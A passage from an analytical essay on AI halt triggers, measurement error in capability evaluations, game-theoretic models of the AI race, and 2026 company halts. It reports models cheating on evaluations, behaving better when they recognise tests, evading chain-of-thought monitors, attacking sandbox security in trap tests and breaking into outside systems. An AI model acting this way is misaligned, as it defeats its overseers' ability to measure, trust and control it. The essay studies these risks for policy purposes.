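The last row matters because a self-improving line could shorten its own doubling time. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become nearly twice as fast by a measure other than task length. If the same happened to task length, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and a trigger set at a quarter would be too late.

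A four-month delay is not especially pessimistic. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic would have taken well over half of that time before anyone could start discussing a halt. Even then, METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were still quite uncertain how to combine it.

The formula also assumes continuous testing, but models arrive in steps. Suppose each generation doubles the capability of the last and testers examine only finished models. A model at 24 per cent of the dangerous level passes under a 25 per cent trigger. Its successor, at 48 per cent, triggers a halt, but capability reaches 96 per cent by the time the halt takes effect, which leaves almost no allowance for measurement error. Restoring that allowance would mean lowering the trigger to 12.5 per cent. Testing during training would help by catching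 the successor before it was finished.

### How large the measurement error is

A factor of two may be too small a margin for error in METR's time horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it is an average over a few successful attempts or, for some tasks, a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) therefore reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. They could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

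So people know how fast the trend is moving better than they know where they are on it, and a trigger depends on where they are. In another example, METR's January revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered one for GPT-4 by 57 per cent, though the models had not changed. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 55 per cent rise equals about eight weeks of progress.

Long tasks matter most for a trigger, but they have the least data. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The set therefore could not have measured well whether a model had reached a 40-hour trigger. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, although finding experts to spend weeks on timed tasks is slow and expensive.

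In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the usual assumption held up fairly well. But if difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks, models' horizons could grow very quickly in that range, and the doubling time that people used to set the trigger would no longer apply.

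OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly a measurement can go wrong. In June METR (2026) tried to estimate its horizon and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
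|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest is roughly level with an earlier Anthropic model's and the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400.

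The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Suppose a developer uses the lowest figure but allows for the true value being 24 times higher. If the delay and the doubling time are both four months, its trigger falls to 1/48 of the dangerous level. If danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, the developer should stop at 200 minutes. GPT-5, a 2025 model, is already past that point, at 214 minutes by METR's revised estimate.

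METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement was reasonable, and nothing since suggests it was wrong. But one sign of a dangerous generation would be a break in that trend, and an evaluator who relies on the trend when a test fails is likely to miss the break.

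### Signs of deception

Most capability tests are reliable only if the model is trying, and behavioural tests are reliable only if it would act the same way unobserved. A model that deceived its developers could defeat both, so signs of deception would be among the most important warnings, though they may also be the easiest to lose.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, reported that models had become more aware of when they were being tested, and that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the apparent improvement in a model's honesty could therefore come from recognising the test. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

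Testers can reduce random error by adding tasks, but if a model behaves better because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will give the same misleading result. This error would tend to make the model look safer than it is, and it would probably grow as models became more perceptive. A fixed stopping margin of two, or of any other number, might therefore be enough for one generation and too little for the next.

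The problem is worse for tests of what a model is inclined to do. METR (2026) is exploring such tests to find out whether a system would take catastrophic actions, as opposed to whether it could. A model can pass a test of good behaviour simply by noticing that it is being tested, whereas it has to be quite capable to pass a hard coding task, whatever it knows about the test.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought, which a person or another AI system can read, has given developers unusually good evidence of what models intend. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reading it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

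OpenAI's finding comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, so it doesn't establish that Astra hides anything unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The company still took the trend seriously and concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

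Several safety researchers were more worried about what other companies would do. They feared that a change in Astra's design would make such designs normal and that competitors would take them further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on a common standard. If he is right, a signal that everyone's safety depends on could disappear because each developer finds it convenient to give it up.

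Some evidence suggests that the loss is not yet severe. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 were 50 per cent reliable on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate it would reach 24 minutes in three more years. So a long, complicated plot would probably still leave traces in such models' written reasoning. The estimate is weak evidence about models with a different design, or about short decisions such as whether to cheat on a particular test.

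A dangerous future model might show no sign of deception. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them, because worse tendencies would then probably have come to light too. But METR also said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If reviewers think it four times as likely that training fixed the faults as that the model learned to hide them, and either would produce an equally clean record, the record would not change those odds. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the two apart, and a normal test before release does not give them that access.

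### Setting the trigger early

A trigger arguably need not be accurate. If people don't know where danger begins, they can set the trigger well below any plausible estimate and accept that they will sometimes stop too soon.

OpenAI did something like this on a small scale. In August it required its strictest security for work involving Astra because the model "may have" a critical level of cyber capability. A significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so the precaution had presumably delayed some of that too. In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Acting on the possibility was right in this case, but the company only had to improve its security, which is much easier than giving up the next generation.

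Measurement error can cause a halt to come too early. Suppose the alarm is triggered at a quarter of the dangerous level, measurements can be off by a factor of two in either direction, and capability doubles every four months. The true level at the time of the alarm could then be as low as an eighth of the dangerous level. The halt would take effect four months later, at a quarter, which is eight months too early. With the 24-fold uncertainty of GPT-5.6 Sol, it could take effect 18 months too early. Better measurement would therefore make stopping safer and reduce the development time lost to a premature halt.

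Some people would gladly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous generation. If missing one is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, it is worth stopping whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent. But if the chance really is 1 per cent each time, 99 alarms in 100 will be false. Investors, staff and governments would have to accept repeated halts that seemed pointless, and the developer would have to take the hundredth alarm as seriously as the first. Any institution would find this hard, even if the arithmetic is correct.

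It is hard to say whether present signals are more likely to raise false alarms or to miss real danger. Naam's comparison suggests that a trigger based on benchmarks would go off too early. But according to Planned Obsolescence, a researcher who now works at METR made forecasts in mid-January of software engineering ability in 2026, and they looked much too conservative a month later. Perhaps people overestimate what today's models can do in practice and underestimate how soon better ones will arrive.

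Combining signals can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose there are four independent signals, each with a 70 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous generation and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. A developer that stops when any one of them appears catches 99 per cent of dangerous generations but also halts for 34 per cent of harmless ones. If it waits for all four, it almost never stops needlessly but catches only 24 per cent of dangerous generations. If it stops when at least two appear, it catches 92 per cent and halts for about 5 per cent of harmless ones.

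The signals are not really independent, because a model that recognised tests and concealed its intentions could suppress several of them at once. It would make sense to include at least one signal that the model cannot easily influence, such as how much compute went into training it, even though compute is a cruder guide to danger than a good test.

A developer could also attach different duties to different triggers. A very early trigger might only require the developer to test more often and rehearse a halt, so a false alarm would cause little disruption. If rehearsal cut the delay in halting from four months to one, the trigger for the halt itself could rise from 25 to 42 per cent of the dangerous level, assuming a four-month doubling time. However quickly the developer could halt, that trigger could not rise above 50 per cent as long as the measurement might be too low by a factor of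 two.

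## Why would competitors continue when all would gain from stopping?

Competitors might believe a timely warning and still carry on, because each can argue that if it stopped alone, it would lose its position and the danger would remain. Conitzer, whose working group had struggled to list conditions for going ahead, used a simple game to examine when that argument holds.

Two players, which may be companies or states, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players. Expected damage is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm 7.5 times as large as the benefit gives r = 0.75. If both start, the damage to each doubles. The table shows only one player's payoffs because the game is symmetric.

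| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only this player starts | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the other player starts | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 0.25, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both end up better off than if neither had started. When r is 0.75, each player still does better by starting, because it gets 0.25 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −0.5 instead of −0.75 if the other starts. But both then end up with −0.5, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, two captured criminals each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both kept silent. The thought experiment originated in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute, according to RAND's *The Race to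 Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

When r is 1.5, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does. So in this version of the game, competitors face a prisoner's dilemma only if r is between 0.5 and 1. Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore implies that the risk is large, but not large enough to deter a developer with no rivals.

### When a second start adds little risk

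Conitzer also considered the opposite assumption about how risks combine, that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second player starting then adds no danger. If r is 1.5, a player who starts loses 0.5 whatever the other does. A player who holds back loses 1.5 if the other starts and nothing if neither starts. Each player should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

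Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to go after the stag if everyone else does, but if the others might leave to hunt hares, it may be wiser to do the same.

Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, a single lit candle will burn it all down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But once one tenant's candles are burning, the other can't make the house safer by holding back, and might as well enjoy their own. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy and thinks people would probably reach it only by habit. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, and although the shops now sell only large ones, each still expects the other to light them. AI developers are likewise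 used to everyone pressing ahead.

The argument for continuing resembles a common argument for starting, that someone else will do it anyway, so we may as well have the benefits. This can be correct for each developer that makes the argument, but it depends on what the others will do. Each developer that acts on it gives the rest more reason to do the same.

Conitzer thinks the right model lies somewhere between his two extremes. He did not work out the cases in between, but the algebra is short. Let a second start add a fraction a of the first one's risk, so that each player gets 1 − (1 + a)r if both start. A player who expects the other to hold back gains by starting if r is below 1. A player who expects the other to start gains by joining in if r is below 1/a. And both prefer starting together to not starting at all if r is below 1/(1 + a). This gives four ranges:

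| Share of risk a second start adds (a) | Starting is good for both | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Starting is self-defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r below 1 | never | r above 1 | never |
| 0.25 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 4 | above 4 |
| 0.5 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| 1 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | above 1 |

The value of a depends on where the danger comes from. If two companies rely on the same alignment method, which either works for both or fails for both, they share a single risk and a is close to 0. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of an accident that ruins both, the chance of at least one accident is 19 per cent, so a is 0.9. Losing control of AI because nobody understood alignment seems closer to the first case, and theft or misuse closer to the second.

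### Enforcement, assurance and information

The right policy depends on which of these ranges the competitors are in. If starting is good for both, they have no reason of their own to stop. But r includes only the damage to the competitors, and if most of the harm would fall on other people, a government might have to stop them anyway.

In a prisoner's dilemma, promises aren't enough because each player gains by breaking them, so someone has to penalize starting. Suppose r is 0.75 and a is 0.5. A player who trusts the other to hold back gains 0.25 by starting, and one who expects the other to start gains 0.625 by starting too. A penalty of 0.3 would therefore deter only a player who trusts the other, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Holding back would be the best choice in every case only if the penalty were above 0.625.

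In a stag hunt, each player needs assurance that the other will hold back. A player gains from starting only if the chance that the other will start exceeds (r − 1)/(r(1 − a)). If a is 0, this threshold is 67 per cent when r is 3, 33 per cent when r is 1.5, and only 9 per cent when r is 1.1. Slight suspicion is therefore enough to restart the race when r is close to 1. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes going it alone as the less risky choice in a stag hunt where trust is lacking. Here that is true only for moderate dangers. If a is 0 and r is above 2, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to start or hold back should hold back.

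The more competitors a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that none will start. Suppose r is 1.5, a is 0, and a developer has ten rivals, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of starting. The chance that at least one starts is 40 per cent, which is above the threshold of one in three, so the developer should start too. With only one such rival, the chance is 5 per cent, so the developer should hold back.

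When r is above 1/a, a player who understands the risk holds back even if the other starts. The players then do not strictly need a treaty or trust, and the best policy is to find out how large r is and make sure everyone who could start knows it.

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) classifies the race as a stag hunt. In its model, whoever builds superintelligence first settles everyone's fate, so a second builder adds no risk. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. This seems to answer people who say that a rival's victory would be too terrible to risk.

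It answers them only in part, because the fear of losing still affects how much assurance a developer needs. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 per cent chance. In the post's model, a developer that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good should build if it thinks its rival is more than 56 per cent likely to build. If it thinks losing is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. One reader of the post also objected that the people in charge may not weigh disaster so heavily against winning. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as a matter of life and death.

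### How racing affects care

Competitors who have already started still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

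A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each sets its safety at µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Cutting safety slightly gives a team a better chance of overtaking its rivals, but it makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more teams, so the added danger does less to deter each team from cutting safety.

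Setting µ at 2, so that capability matters a good deal more than recklessness, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effects of the number of teams and the enmity between them are unsurprising, but the effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks it would not have taken without that knowledge. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 thus allows a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

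These results have exceptions. With µ at 6, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is lower when the teams know each other's capabilities (42 per cent) than when each knows only its own (56 per cent).

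No team in this model can refuse to race, since even a team at full safety keeps building. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, and that each can choose only a normal or an accelerated programme. They find that countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. These models can help explain the pace of development, but they rule out stopping by assumption.

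### Unequal leads

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The outcome depends largely on the harm from losing control of superintelligence relative to the gain from winning safely.

Suppose neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything, and luck plays a small part. Under the formulas, a joint pause becomes stable once C passes about 1.6, but a state that expects its rival to race should keep racing until C reaches about 8.9. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If luck plays twice as large a part, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less certain to win.

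Suppose one state has a lead that would normally give it an 88 per cent chance of winning, and C is 2. The leader does best to pause even if the follower races. The follower does best to race, because its chance of winning against a pausing leader rises from 12 to 38 per cent. The follower would join a pause only if C were above about 3.6. The leader's pause is worthwhile in this model because it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to just under 6, but a joint stop would require persuading the follower.

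A leader can also use its lead to work on safety. A company that is three months ahead can test and repair its systems for three months before anyone catches up. That helps, but a halt took four months in the earlier examples, and a company can use its lead only once.

### Repeated moves

Real competitors can also watch one another and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a constant rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is level with or behind safety research. If it gets ahead, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

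Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing at full speed adds 20 per cent a year to a firm's profits and takes 10 per cent a year off its rival's, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing is therefore worth an extra 5 per cent a year to each firm, and if the annual risk of disaster is constant and below 5 per cent, the firms won't slow to that pace.

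Between 5 and 10 per cent, both firms do better by pacing, and each can keep the other pacing without a government by threatening to race permanently if it breaks away. But racing is also stable in this range, because a firm that slows down alone loses 10 per cent of growth a year. Above 10 per cent, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at full speed is no longer stable.

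The faster profits grow, the more risk firms will accept. If both profit effects were five times as large, the two thresholds would be 25 and 50 per cent a year. Those figures are alarming, but Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as a loss of profits. The people who run AI companies presumably also want to stay alive, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

The firms also need to start pacing themselves early. In this model, a leader may halt and let its rival catch up because it expects both to pace themselves afterward. But if safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it, so it keeps racing indefinitely despite the danger.

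Pacing requires each firm to be able to see what the other is doing. If firms keep new models internal for half a year, a firm that secretly goes from half speed to full speed gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival can react. Such long delays can make pacing impossible to sustain in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who can see a company's internal models.

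Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually made a race more dangerous. In a race that teams run only once, a team that learns a rival is close behind may cut corners, and nobody can retaliate. In a repeated game, information also exposes cheating, so the others can retaliate. Competitors need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreed speed, but it may be better if they learn little about how the others build their models.

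### Different beliefs and outside pressure

Most of these games assume that the players agree on the risk. Suppose a is 0.5, one developer thinks r is 0.75, and another thinks it is 1.5. The first will start whatever the second does. The second would prefer that both stop, but it expects the first to start, so it starts too. One optimistic developer is therefore enough to start a race that most of the others fear.

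The heads of the frontier developers seem to hold different views of the risk. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes that the world is taking the danger more seriously. They may be right, but most people who sign letters and answer polls don't decide whether to race.

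The people who decide whether to continue also answer to investors. Martin, a former US Treasury official, reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown in September, and that AI stocks fell in the following days. Altman did say, however, that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Martin also describes a fatalism in the industry, the belief that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually build it.

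Investors have since become harder to please. Anthropic raised US$119.5 billion in its November listing, but its shares fell 8.5 per cent on their second day of trading, The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* reports. Three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun, are considering or preparing share sales. OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, and CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc* notes that it and Anthropic seek money largely from the same institutions. A company that stopped alone would have to ask those institutions to keep funding it while its rival kept releasing better models.

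A joint slowdown might suit the same companies financially. Prensa Económica's *Por qué los líderes de la IA están pidiendo frenar*, an opinion column, notes that spacing out large training runs by three or six months saves a great deal of money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI depend on outside capital, whereas Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for the race from other profits. The column suggests that the richest competitors have the least financial reason to agree to a stop, though it doesn't show that anyone's concern for safety is insincere.

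Governments have similar reasons to hesitate before stopping AI development. About 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A halt could therefore hurt many voters who have never used the technology. Roussel and colleagues say that an American government facing an election within four years may favour policies against the country's long-term interest.

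National rivalry makes stopping harder. After a 2025 public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping would give China an enormous advantage. He cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. His objection to a unilateral stop is reasonable, but it is much weaker against a joint stop, because China would be giving up its programme too.

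### Is the race overstated?

The race may matter less than the competitors believe. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud*, an opinion piece, argues that the idea that whoever builds the smartest AI will rule the industry looks misguided. Models are getting more expensive to build, while the price of using them is falling. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon own the data centres and the customer relationships, so they can profit whichever model a business chooses.

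Stopping is easier if coming first is worth less. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two level states, if losing safely is worth 30 per cent of winning instead of nothing, a joint pause becomes stable once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Under the same assumption, a state should pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 5.9 instead of 8.9. But commercial and military prizes differ, and a government could accept everything in the opinion piece and still fear that superintelligence would let a rival dominate it.

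Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But they argue that, on these assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is strategically sound. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation becomes possible once a model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation.

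These arguments make it doubtful that competitors are bound to race. Calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma may even do harm by persuading each developer that the others will never stop. But racing is also stable in a stag hunt, and the competitors are already racing, so they won't stop unless someone changes what they expect of one another. The cheap models that reduce the reward for coming first may make this harder, because they also let more competitors keep up, and all of them would have to join a stop.

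## What have AI companies done after promising to stop?

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out what each company must do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic has since withdrawn its main promise, but in 2026 both companies halted some of their work while competing closely with each other.

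### From threshold to duty

A policy of this kind starts from severe harms, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. For each harm, the company sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make the harm much more likely, and lists the safeguards it needs before it handles a model with that ability. It then tests its models, though such tests are uncertain. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company has to wait until they are, but a company that prepares them in time never has to stop. The threshold is therefore a trigger, and the safeguards are the resumption condition.

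It also matters whether the duty covers developing a model or only releasing it, since an unreleased model can still do harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level, the highest, needs them during development too.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea it borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

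The new policy, version 3.0, still includes a weaker duty. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay that imagines Anthropic discovering that a model is unsafe, quotes the policy's appendix. If Anthropic has a lead over its competitors, it must delay development until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up the lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So the duty could last a few months at most, and a company level with its rivals would have no such duty.

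In the essay's scenario, Anthropic has a two-month lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of market value for each day it waits, or about $120 billion if it waits until the lead is gone. Under that pressure, it probably tries the cheapest repairs first instead of halting its training runs at once.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's position with numbers. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But if a joint stop raised the chance to 95 per cent, Anthropic should stop alone whenever it thought its rivals were more than 57 per cent likely to follow. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals, as most presumably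 do, could make the same defence.

Amodei believes that companies follow good examples. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That is some evidence for his view, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation of models.

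Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why Amodei would notice if he were wrong and then stop. The objection is fair, because outsiders cannot check a promise that depends on what the chief executive believes. With a published threshold, they would know when to expect a halt and could complain if none came.

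Version 3.0 relies more on published goals. In February, for example, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an automated way of finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October. The work is useful, and a public goal makes it easier to hold Anthropic to account. But Anthropic can change its goals, and missing a deadline does not oblige it to stop training.

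### OpenAI's highest danger level

OpenAI has kept its thresholds, although a 2025 revision of its framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. On 7 August it said an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September.

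A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered two unknown flaws during that test. With experts supervising, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser.

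OpenAI did not abandon Astra over these results. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it concluded that it had them. In tests that tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never tried, which is encouraging unless it recognised the traps.

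OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and the company's president thought it might mark the arrival of AGI.

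A model at the highest danger level in OpenAI's policy reached customers within about four weeks, with restrictions. These may well prevent a good deal of misuse, but they apply to customers. OpenAI can still use the model to build the next one, subject to its own security and monitoring.

### The halts of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models. The table lists the main halts at OpenAI and Anthropic from then until the end of November. Two involve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and one involves pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

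| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Limited code execution, restored fairly quickly | Varied by job | New security controls for each job |
| OpenAI, July–August | Same break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research, product work | Two weeks | Stronger research security, wider monitoring |
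| OpenAI, until 28 August | Same break-in | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | More than two weeks | Stricter security, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Signs that Astra was Critical | Astra's release, and Astra jobs without the strictest security | Astra jobs that met the standard | 27 days until release | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
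| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during evaluations | External cyber evaluations, higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | — |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing and, it seems, service to customers | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | A better balance of capability and unauthorised behaviour |
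| Anthropic, autumn | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Use of existing models | Open-ended | Better filters |
| Anthropic, November | None; a precaution | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

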